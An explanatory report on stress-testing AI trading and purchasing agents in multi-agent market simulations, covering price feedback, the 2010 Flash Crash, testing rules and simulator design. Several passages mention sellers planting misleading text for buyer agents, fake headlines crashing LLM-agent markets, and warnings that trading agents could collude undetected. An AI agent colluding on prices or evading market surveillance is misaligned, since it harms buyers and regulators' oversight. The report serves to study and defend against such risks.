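# Stress-testing AI trading and purchasing agents in multi-agent market simulations

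## Trading agents, purchasing agents and the games they play

A trading agent is an AI system that decides on and places orders for financial assets on someone's behalf. A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for goods or services, negotiates over them and pays for them on someone's behalf. The counterparty, or other side of the trade or purchase, may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI agent. Because many such agents can meet in one market, researchers and central banks have begun to test them together in multi-agent simulations, where each agent's actions change the market conditions the others face. A stress test in such a simulation puts the agents in rare or hostile situations, such as a sudden fall in prices or a seller that tries to deceive them, and records the effect on each agent and on the market as a whole.

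### From input to order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and divides a trading agent into four parts. Perception takes in prices, news and charts. Memory holds the current context and a searchable store of past episodes. Reasoning turns these into a proposed action, either directly or after the agent criticises its own draft or plans some steps ahead. Execution converts the proposal into orders, which can mean cutting a large order into slices, choosing where to send them and allowing for delays and fees. The agent then stores the results in memory.

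Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep 10% of her savings in energy shares, and a rally lifts them to 12% of the total. The agent reads the new prices, looks up the instruction, calculates that it must sell a sixth of the holding, and sends the sale to the exchange in several small orders. Many systems in the research literature don't take that last step. Only 80 of the 185 studies described a system that issued tradable actions and tested them in a backtest, a simulation or live trading. The rest covered forecasting models, single components and background.

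A purchasing agent runs a similar loop with different inputs and outputs. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave "refill my fridge" as an example of a request people may soon make. To carry it out, an agent reads product listings, reviews and perhaps messages from sellers, then makes an offer, a counter-offer or a payment. A share price can also mislead, but much of what a purchasing agent reads comes from parties with an interest in the sale, and product descriptions are written as advertisements.

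### Learned by trial or built on language

Two families of methods produce such agents. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each one, such as profit, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Q-learning, a simple and much-studied version, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it replaces the estimate with (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets the weight on later rewards. A pricing program of this type starts with arbitrary estimates and may need many thousands of rounds before its prices settle, at levels that depend on the opponents it faced while learning.

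A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue text, and an agent built on one takes its task in ordinary language. It can place a sensible order from the start because its training text covered markets, and it can use information that doesn't fit into a table of numbers, such as a news story or a seller's message. But rewording its instructions can change its trades, and it can mistake text planted by a stranger for an instruction. A few companies supply most of the strongest models, so thousands of unconnected customers may be running agents on the same one.

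The two families overlap. Xia and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the ways LLM-based trading agents adapt, alongside training on examples and learning from material in the prompt. The difference in origin still matters a good deal to someone running a simulation, because a Q-learner's behaviour is a product of the simulation that trained it, while an LLM agent already has tendencies from training elsewhere, which the simulation can only reveal.

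### Order books, marketplaces and principals

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at £10.01, 200 at £10.02 and 300 at £10.05. An agent that orders 400 shares at once buys all the shares at the two lower prices and 100 at £10.05. It pays £10.025 a share on average, and the cheapest remaining offer is now £10.05, four pence higher than before. The change in price caused by buying or selling a given quantity is called price impact. If a second agent then orders 400 shares, it can buy only 200 at £10.05 and has to pay more for the rest. The price an agent pays therefore depends on how many other agents have placed similar orders, and how recently.

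Impact also depends on how full the book is. Much of a market's liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) comes from market makers, firms that keep offers to both buy and sell in the book and earn the gap between the two prices. They can usually withdraw their offers when they become alarmed. A wave of selling then meets very few buyers, as happened in US markets during the Flash Crash of May 2010.

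Consumer goods are more often sold in a two-sided marketplace, a platform that connects buyers and sellers and becomes more useful to each side as the other grows. Hotel-booking sites are one example. The platform also decides which offers appear first, so a purchasing agent that reads only the top of the list in effect lets the platform make part of its decision.

Long before AI, economists used "agent" to mean anyone who acts for another person or firm, called the principal. Problems arise when the agent's aims differ from the principal's, or when the principal cannot check what the agent did. An AI agent has no salary to protect, but its instructions may describe the principal's wishes poorly, and its supplier may take a commission from sellers. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer authorised the agent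 trying to act on her account, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Breeden counts consent, dispute resolution and liability for mistaken payments among the biggest open issues in agentic commerce.

### A game between two sellers

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete rule for acting, such as "always charge £10" or "match yesterday's lowest price". An LLM agent's strategy is the rule that its model, instructions and tools together produce in practice, and quite possibly nobody has written it down.

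Two sellers offer the same item, which costs each of them £6 to supply. Each can charge £10 or £9. A hundred buyers come every day, and they all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table gives the daily profits, with seller A's first.

| | B charges £10 | B charges £9 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges £10** | £200, £200 | £0, £300 |
| **A charges £9** | £300, £0 | £150, £150 |

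A best response is the strategy that pays a player most, given what the others do. If B charges £10, A earns £200 by matching and £300 by undercutting, so £9 is A's best response. If B charges £9, A earns nothing at £10 and £150 at £9, so £9 is again its best response. B's payoffs are the same. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in this game is for both sellers to charge £9.

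Both sellers would earn more at £10, but every buyer saves a pound at £9, so whether the equilibrium is a bad outcome depends on whose interests count. The analysis changes if the sellers face the same payoffs every day. Suppose each charges £10 for as long as the other does, and switches to £9 for good after any cut. A seller that cuts its price gains £100 on the first day and then loses £50 a day, so the gain is gone after two more days. If the sellers care enough about later profits, holding the price at £10 is a best response, and the high price is an equilibrium of the repeated game even if the sellers never communicate.

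Some games have several equilibria even when the players meet only once. Suppose a purchasing agent and a shop can deal only if both use the same payment system, and one of the two available systems is slower and more expensive for everybody. If both use the worse system, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it even though both using the better system is also an equilibrium.

### Deployment by late 2026

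Private investors can already let AI agents trade for them. The US online broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents earlier in 2026, and in September it launched Robinhood Agents, a feature for deploying automated trading models inside its mobile app, as Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours* reported. Robinhood has 28.7 million customers with funded accounts, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*, though that figure includes customers who don't use agents. If one customer in a hundred switched on an agent, 287,000 agents would be trading at the same broker.

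Shopping has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with a person still making the purchase. Technology firms, payment companies and merchants are working to automate that final step. Several are developing protocols, which are shared rules for the messages that agents exchange with one another and with merchants. Breeden worried that this could lead to fragmentation and "walled gardens". Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that applications to the AI testing schemes of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, have risen by roughly half in a year and include several agentic payment pilots.

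Surveys of financial firms give higher figures, which should be read with care. The broadcaster CNA cited a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. CIO Dive reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The highest figure comes from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents. But according to Legal 500's summary, most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out, and the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

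So "deployed an agent" can mean anything from using a research assistant to giving a system its own authority to trade, and the surveys mostly show how common research assistants have become. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon drew a similar lesson about AI in general from a global survey, noting that around 80% of firms are adopting it but that there is a significant gap between early experiments and use across a whole institution. Breeden judged from the evidence that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she said this could change quickly.

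Professional traders doubt that it will. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (Ben St. Clair, 2026), published by the trade publication Risk.net on 20 November, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious stake in the answer, but they are also close to the decisions, and their view fits the finding that people still make and execute most of them. The argument from relationships seems strongest where dealers negotiate large trades with clients they know. It seems much weaker on an exchange, where the order book is anonymous, and it hardly applies to retail customers who trade through an app.

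### The central banks' concern

Bank of England officials have grown more worried about AI in financial markets. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that semi-autonomous trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, or might make markets more volatile, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, a report on his speech. In October 2025 he nevertheless told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding, and it rejected the committee's charge that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach, Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

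Breeden gave the fullest statement of the concern on 30 June 2026, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. If agents "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", she said, they "could amplify volatility in stress", and more so if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. On this view, authorities have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. In Project Logos, the Bank of England is experimenting with simulations that might show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that such work could also explore safeguards, including switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

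In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month covered similar risks, including what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In the United States, Barr gave a longer list of risks, which included market manipulation by self-learning algorithms and bank runs accelerated by customers' legitimate agents moving deposits faster than the usual safeguards can handle.

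These warnings are all about what could happen. Breeden's speech cites no market disruption that AI agents have caused. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but they had cyberattacks, AI-related financing and disappointing AI earnings in mind. With so little history to study, simulation is one of the few ways to examine the danger in advance.

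A simulation has to distinguish four mechanisms, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An adversarial counterparty gains by making an agent decide badly, as when a seller writes a product page to mislead the buyer's AI. This can happen in a market that otherwise works well. In an information cascade, agents rationally ignore their own information and copy those before them, so a few mistaken early trades can set the direction for everyone who comes later. A coordination failure can occur without deceit or error. When investors run on a fund, each is right to withdraw because the others are withdrawing, although all of them would have done better to stay. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Each agent does well as measured by its own seller's profits, but buyers bear the loss.

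## Why tests of a single agent miss equilibrium problems

Developers usually test a trading or purchasing agent by running it alone. They feed it recorded prices, invented customers or prepared messages and check what it does. A test of one agent against inputs that do not respond to it is a single-agent test. Such tests catch many faults, and a firm that skipped them would be reckless. But they leave open what will happen in the market, for reasons that form a short argument:

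- A single-agent test holds the rest of the market fixed.
- The outcome in a market depends on the strategies of all its participants together.
- Deployment changes the rest of the market, because customers run many copies of a successful agent and other participants adapt to it.
- So an agent's success in the test does not establish that the market outcome will be acceptable.

Let u(s, e) be the result that strategy s achieves in environment e. A single-agent test measures u(s, e₀), where e₀ is the environment that the developer recorded or wrote. Once N customers use the strategy, each copy instead faces e(s, N), an environment that depends partly on s itself. The test result carries over only if e(s, N) is close to e₀, and the test does not measure how close they are.

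Even with just one opponent, as in the pricing game between two sellers, a test that holds seller B's price fixed would overstate seller A's profit from undercutting. The measured profit would be twice what A earns once B cuts its price too.

A clean record in single-agent tests is weak evidence about whether a market full of tested agents will go wrong. Agents' reactions can destabilize a market, but they can also calm it, as when investors buy because a price has fallen.

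### What each kind of test holds fixed

A unit test gives one component of the agent a prepared input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a developer might check that the agent correctly calculates how many shares to sell when a holding has grown too large. Everything outside that component stays fixed, including the rest of the agent.

A backtest runs the whole strategy through recorded prices and adds up what it would have earned. Because the price history is fixed, the next price is the same whether the agent sells 30 shares or 30 million. Developers can deduct an estimated cost for each trade, but many researchers do not report doing so. Of the 80 studies of working trading agents in the survey by Xia and colleagues, only 47 reported transaction costs, 47 explained how a simulated order turned into a trade, and 48 dealt with survivorship bias, the error of testing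 on companies that are known to have lasted. These omissions can inflate an agent's results even when it has no influence on the market, so they add to the problem of interaction.

An integration test connects the agent to the systems around it, such as a data feed and a broker's order system, and checks that they work together. The broker's system may now accept or reject the agent's orders, but the other traders are still absent or follow a script.

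In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the agent decide badly, for instance with false news or a misleading offer. A tester who changes tactics after each answer goes somewhat beyond a single-agent test, because the agent faces an opponent that responds. But the rest of the population stays fixed. If the tester gets one agent to sell its holding, the exercise does not show what happens when the same news reaches a thousand copies of the agent in the same minute, or how other traders react to the resulting orders.

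### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose N agents hold shares in the same company, and each sells 30 shares for every 1% fall in the price. Each share sold lowers the price by 0.0001%. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

The agents respond by selling 30N shares between them, which lowers the price by a further 30N × 0.0001%, or 0.003N%. Call this ratio the feedback, g = 0.003N. It is the further fall that each 1% fall produces. The further fall sets off more selling, which lowers the price by another g²%, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total fall in per cent is

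1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

A shorter way to get the same answer is to solve x = 1 + gx, because the final fall (x) must equal the original shock (1) plus the fall caused by the selling it triggers (gx).

| Number of agents | Feedback g | Final fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 1.003% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.43% |
| 300 | 0.9 | 10% |
| More than 333 | Above 1 | No stable price until holdings run out |

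A backtest of this agent would find nothing wrong. The recorded price falls by 1%, the agent sells 30 shares, and the next price comes from the record. A developer who allowed for the agent's own price impact would find an extra fall of 0.003%, far too small to worry about. But the 300 copies in the group, all running the same correct code and placing the same modest orders, together turn a 1% fall into a 10% fall.

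A cautious trial with 100 agents would also mislead. Selling by 300 agents adds nine percentage points to the fall, but a developer who saw 100 agents add 0.43 points might reasonably expect about 1.3. Above 333 agents, each round of selling is larger than the one before, and the price keeps falling until the agents have nothing left to sell or other buyers step in. The formula is unreliable just below that number, where it gives falls of more than 100%, because it assumes that each sale lowers the price by the same percentage, which would not hold for a real share over so wide a range.

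The agents also might not learn to stop following the rule. An agent that expects the other 299 to sell does better by selling before them, so it may gain nothing by being the only one to abandon it. The fall is therefore an equilibrium problem as well as a result of adding up their sales.

Other participants can greatly change the size of the fall. Suppose bargain hunters buy 4,000 shares for every 1% fall. With 300 agents, net selling per 1% fall drops from 9,000 shares to 5,000, g drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and the final fall is 2%. If the bargain hunters get scared and leave, the final fall is 10% again, even though none of the 300 agents has changed.

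### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a steep fall in price that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US derivatives and securities regulators.

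At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already volatile and liquidity thinning, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up about 3,300 contracts, then aggressively sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. As these traders passed contracts to one another, volume rose, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Just afterwards, the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to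 recover.

The trouble spread to individual shares. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* summarised the staffs' account, in which participants withdrew from the market and liquidity disappeared. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by over 60% from those moments earlier. Yet the main indices ended the day only about 3% down.

The selling algorithm would probably have passed a backtest. Tying sales to volume is a common way to keep a large order from disrupting a market, and the recorded volume used in a backtest does not rise in response to the algorithm's sales. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume requires about 830,000 contracts of total trading, so the speed of the sale, which took 20 minutes on 6 May, depended on how much others traded.

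Trade-by-trade data show that during the 13 minutes of decline, investors who were reducing their positions, rather than passing contracts along, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors on the buying side took only about 50,000. In the 23 minutes of recovery, the same type of seller sold even more, over 110,000 contracts, but buyers took at least as many and the price rose. Heavy selling alone therefore can't explain the fall, which also happened because not enough buyers had arrived yet.

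The cause of the crash is still disputed. The two commissions "expressed no view" on their own staffs' findings. The mutual fund's order cannot account for all the selling, since investors sold more in 13 minutes than the entire program sold in 20. The role of high-frequency traders is equally disputed. Sixteen such accounts traded over 1,455,000 contracts that day, almost a third of the total, but rarely held more than about 3,000 at once. This may mean that they did not start the crash, because they never built up a large position to sell. They may still have made it worse, because with so little room for inventory they had to compete with the mutual fund for scarce buyers.

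In 2015 US authorities identified another possible contributor to the crash when they charged a trader working from London with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed remains contested, and reconstructions in simulated markets have not settled the question. In all these accounts, other participants reacted to somebody's orders, and a test of the mutual fund's algorithm against a fixed record would have left those reactions out.

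### What existing rules make firms test

In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, which applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. The EU later adopted two standards, known as RTS 6 and RTS 7. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. RTS 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers exchanges and other trading venues. The main duties under these rules differ in how much of the market they cover.

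| Duty | Rule | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| The firm checks that its algorithm exchanges orders and data correctly with the venue | RTS 6 | One algorithm |
| The firm tests its systems at twice its own peak message and trading volumes of the past six months | RTS 6 | One firm's systems |
| The broker blocks orders above preset credit or capital thresholds | Rule 15c3-5 | One broker and its customers |
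| The firm tests that its algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions" | RTS 6 | Market-wide aim, but a test of one firm's algorithm |
| The venue monitors members' orders in real time, singly and added together | RTS 7 | All trading on that venue, after deployment |
| The venue keeps automatic mechanisms ready to halt or restrict trading | RTS 7 | All trading on that venue, after deployment |

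The duty to avoid disorderly trading comes closest to requiring a test of market-wide effects. A firm must test in an environment separate from live trading, either its own or one supplied by a venue or vendor. The venue must offer either a simulation that reproduces its market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or dummy securities for practice trades. But members do not have to use these facilities. They must certify that they tested the algorithm and explain how, but the venue does not have to check whether the method was adequate. Firms also do not have to find out which algorithms their competitors are running. In the worked example, 300 firms could each test one agent, find an extra fall of 0.003% and sign the certificate in good faith.

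Stress testing under RTS 6 shows whether a firm's computers and controls can handle twice its own peak volume. It doesn't show how the price would behave if 300 other firms doubled their volume at the same moment. Venues also run stress tests, with simulated activity by their members, but again to find failures of hardware, software and communications.

RTS 6 also requires limits at launch on how many instruments an algorithm trades, its orders and positions, and how many venues it uses. A limited launch is more informative than a backtest because real traders respond to the algorithm's orders, but the algorithm is still rare among the market's participants at that stage.

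In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to control their risks so that they don't endanger other market participants or "the stability of the financial system", a phrase quoted in *Market Access* by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The required controls are narrower than that purpose. They must stop orders that exceed preset thresholds or break rules that apply before an order is entered, Courthouse News reported. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of these controls, on which the firm's chief executive bases an annual certificate. A broker can therefore comply fully without estimating how its customers' agents would interact with those of another broker.

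The most recent guidance addresses AI directly but still focuses on the individual firm. In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a non-binding supervisory briefing. It suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component or replacing a data feed, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. If a supplier updates the model behind an LLM agent, this advice would seem to apply to that agent and every other agent built on the model, but the briefing does not call for testing them together.

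One group of agents falls outside the testing rules. According to ESMA, an algorithm that only points out an investment opportunity to a trader does not count as algorithmic trading, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either. Many agents at financial firms work this way. If several hundred traders follow the same assistant's advice to sell, they can produce the same feedback as the agents in the example, only more slowly.

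### Objections and replies

Most agents trade too little to move the price of a large company's shares, so an agent that manages one customer's savings can safely treat prices as given. The same is often true of a crowd of agents if they decide independently. If each of 300 agents tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell 30 shares, most of the orders would cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 520 shares (30 × √300). If all 300 sold, the imbalance would be 9,000 shares. Treating prices as given therefore becomes less safe as agents' decisions become more alike, and agents that share a model and a news feed have an obvious reason to decide alike.

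*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) says that Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. If their orders are spread over thousands of companies, they may barely move the price of a heavily traded share, though the danger is greater in shares with little liquidity. The 2010 crash shows that reactions can amplify a huge order, since the mutual fund's program produced the largest net change in any trader's daily E-mini position since the start of that year. It is weak evidence that many small orders can do comparable damage. That claim rests on simulations and on arithmetic like that of the worked example.

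A developer can add a model of the market's response to a single-agent test, so that the price falls each time the agent sells instead of following recorded prices. This improves the test, and may be enough where the agent is rare and the other traders behave steadily. But the model can badly underestimate the response if many similar agents start trading after it is estimated. In the example, a sale by one trader acting alone lowers the price by 0.0001% a share. If 300 agents are waiting to sell on any fall, the same sale triggers theirs too, and the final effect is 1/(1 − g) times as large, or 0.001% a share. A model estimated before those agents arrived would be wrong by a factor of ten. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that relationships found in past data can stop holding once a new policy changes people's behaviour.

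The developer could correct the model by including the number of other agents, their selling rule and the reactions of the remaining traders. The test would then be accurate, but it would effectively be a multi-agent simulation. Firms can also measure their impact in live trading and adjust their limits as they go, which ESMA calls good practice where feasible. These measurements reflect how current market participants react, but they are only available after deployment, and measurements from a calm week may be a poor guide to impact on a day when the buyers have left.

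The best-supported objection is that hard limits on each agent would be enough, whatever the agents decide. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with agents that decide as three current LLMs do. When 400 of them sold on falling prices, a crash on the scale of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, and the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and hard loss limits, both placed outside the language model, removed both effects, and the result held across 15 variations of the set-up. Wang and Saxena also examined the code of seven published trading-agent programs. None enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model, though these were research programs that did not place orders themselves.

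This is good evidence for limits, but it came from a test of the population, and it would be hard to choose the right limit without such a test. If each agent in the worked example can sell at most 100 shares, selling by 300 agents can add at most 3 percentage points to the fall, compared with 9 without the limit. With 3,000 agents, the same limit allows sales of 300,000 shares and a further fall of 30 points. Even if a limit makes one agent safe, we can't work out the total selling it allows without knowing how many agents there are. The form of the limit also matters, since a stop-loss order is an instruction to sell after a fall and can deepen a crash in simulation.

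ESMA already applies this reasoning within a firm. In its briefing, ESMA considers it insufficient to limit the individual slices when an algorithm splits a large order, and expects the firm to check their running total against the original order. Three hundred customers' agents selling the same share are much like those slices, except that no firm placed an original order, so no firm is responsible for the total.

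Limits on order size and losses do not prevent every failure, either. If two pricing agents both refuse to sell below £10, neither exceeds any limit on order size or makes a loss. A price ceiling would stop them, but whoever set it would first have to work out what the sellers would have charged if they had competed.

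## How a multi-agent stress test is built

A multi-agent stress test needs a market mechanism, background agents that trade in it, an agent under test, a scenario, measures and a pass rule. A poor choice of any of these can produce a reassuring but nearly meaningless result. Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which hundreds of LLM-driven agents traded a single stock, is a useful running example because it is simple and they varied nearly every part of it.

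### The market mechanism

The mechanism turns orders into trades and prices. Wang and Saxena used a formula that changed the price every second of a simulated hour by λ times the net order flow (shares bought minus shares sold), plus a small random amount. The price impact of one share, λ, started at $0.0004 and could rise fivefold as the price became more volatile, to imitate how liquidity thinned in 2010.

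Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used a formula that looks almost the same:

new price = old price + δ × (net order flow ÷ N),

where N is the number of agents and δ sets the strength of the impact. The division by N makes a great difference. If 100 agents sell 10 shares each, the price falls by 10δ, and if 1,000 agents do so, it still falls by 10δ. This suited their question, which was how prices change as LLM traders make up a larger share of the market. But nobody could use such a market to find the number of agents at which selling becomes dangerous, because the formula cancels out the number. In Wang and Saxena's market, 1,000 sellers push the price ten times as hard as 100.

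A backtest can't provide that number either. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks that feed false information to LLM trading agents, acknowledges this limitation in its own backtest.

### Kinds of simulator

Order-book simulators need no formula for price impact, because a large order moves the price by using up the standing offers. The best-known is ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), which is open-source. Its simulated exchange and the agents send each other messages in a format modelled on NASDAQ's. The exchange matches each incoming order with the best price on the other side of the book, taking the oldest order first when prices are equal. A central queue delays every message to account for network latency and the agent's computing time. An agent that thinks for four minutes therefore trades on four-minute-old prices, as it would in a real market.

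The original design was poorly suited to learning agents, and an extension called ABIDES-Gym allowed only one. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) pointed out in *ABIDES-MARL* that if several learning agents could each interrupt the simulation, one might see a price that already reflected another's order from the same round. It would then learn to exploit a leak that no real market has. They fixed this by letting a single program pause the market, show every learning agent the same state, and collect all their orders before trading resumes. Such detail slows the simulation. *KineticSim* (2026) runs market simulations faster by using graphics processors, but lists continuous double auctions, the kind of trading that an order book supports, as future work.

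Generative models instead learn order flow from trading records. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 524 million parameters on records from more than 9,000 US shares. The model predicts the next event, such as an order to buy a certain quantity at a certain price. A matching engine executes it, and the model uses the updated state of the market to make its next prediction. The researchers compared simulated and real price changes using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical. For price changes over ten seconds, the distance was 0.013 for TradeFM, 0.039 for a standard statistical model of order flow and 0.376 for traders that place random orders. TradeFM was slightly worse than the statistical model at reproducing the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

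This is impressive realism for ordinary trading, but TradeFM isn't a stress-testing tool yet, though Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues name that as a possible future use. Before training, they put all order sizes above the 99th percentile into one special category, so the model can't distinguish a large order from an enormous one. When it generates a whole market's order flow, the orders also don't come from individual traders with aims, so a tester can't use it to find out what would happen if 300 of the traders adopted a new rule. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) avoids part of this problem with a hybrid that puts a learned model of order flow into ABIDES as one background trader, next to agents with their own strategies.

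Researchers test purchasing agents in simulated marketplaces, where LLM agents search listings and exchange messages, because an order book is usually the wrong model for purchasing. Magentic Marketplace, built at Microsoft, is one example. The simplest simulations are stylised games, like the pricing game between two sellers, in which a tester can calculate the equilibrium exactly and measure how far the agents are from it.

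| Simulator | Represents | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Order book (ABIDES and its successors) | Queues, delays, price impact, individual traders | Realistic behaviour, unless the tester supplies it |
| Generative order flow (TradeFM) | The statistical patterns of recorded trading | Traders' aims, and events unlike the training data |
| LLM marketplace | Search, persuasion, haggling, choice of seller | Usually the fine timing and price impact of an exchange |
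| Stylised game or price formula | One mechanism, with a known or easily checked answer | Nearly everything else |

Testers should choose a simulation based on the failure they are looking for. A stylised game can show whether two pricing agents keep prices high, but not whether an exchange would run out of buyers.

### The background agents

Most of a simulated market's behaviour comes from its background agents, so if a tester chooses them badly, the results may reflect them more than the agent under test. One option is to replay history, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) describes how ABIDES can reproduce a past period from recorded order-book data. The replayed orders are real but, as in a backtest, they can't respond to the agent under test.

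Traders can also follow simple rules. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes two types of trader that come with ABIDES. "Zero intelligence" agents make largely random offers around their own valuation, while belief learners use recent orders to estimate whether an offer will succeed. In Wang and Saxena's market, value traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below the share's true value of $100. Halving this demand doubled the price drop caused by a large sell order, from 9.2% to 18.4%, with no AI agents in the market.

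The background can matter even more than that. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, built a market of 100 traders of four types and used three sources for the settings that govern the traders' behaviour, such as how readily they cancel orders. When the settings were drawn from broad ranges that assumed almost nothing, 0.8% of 500 runs crashed, compared with 15.2% when they came from earlier studies and 17.6% when an LLM proposed them after receiving data on 66 sharp falls in the price of Bitcoin futures. The crash rate differed by a factor of 22 although the market's rules were the same throughout. Choosing among such settings is a matter of calibration, but a tester without data can at least report results for several.

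Another weakness of fixed rules is that real counterparties learn. Cheridito and colleagues found that strategies tuned to buy a large position under a fixed price-impact rule did poorly against market makers that adapted. Measures such as exploitability and regret address this problem directly.

### The agent under test and its stand-in

A tester can put the whole product into the simulated market, with its memory, tools and limits, or only the language model that makes the decisions. Wang and Saxena used minimal agents, each managing 300 shares and deciding once every 240 seconds, the delay they had measured in a published system called TradingAgents. With 400 agents following DeepSeek's model, shortening the delay to 60 seconds increased the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 35.9%, so testing a model at the wrong decision speed can misstate the size of a crash by a factor of about two.

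Calling a model live for every decision is expensive. If each agent decides every 240 seconds, 400 agents need 6,000 calls for a one-hour run and 300,000 for 50 runs of a single setting. Testers often use a cheaper stand-in that draws the agents' decisions from answers the model gave in advance. Wang and Saxena showed each model 108 market situations three times, which took 324 calls per model, and interpolated between them. Because the stand-in is an ordinary program, testers can also repeat a run exactly.

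This saving makes the results less precise. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and existing loss, so they checked how much the results depended on them by redrawing the nine answers at random 30 times. The share of runs in which a moderate wave of selling became a crash ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0% to 100% with 800 agents based on Google's Gemini model. The test therefore can't show whether the Gemini agents are dangerous in that scenario.

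They also compared the stand-in with live decisions by OpenAI's model, using 10,003 calls in the ten minutes after a fake headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs under both methods, and with 400 agents it crashed in all 5. This is good support for the main results, but the model they checked never traded on price changes alone, so the comparison provides no evidence about the two models whose reactions to falling prices were the uncertain part.

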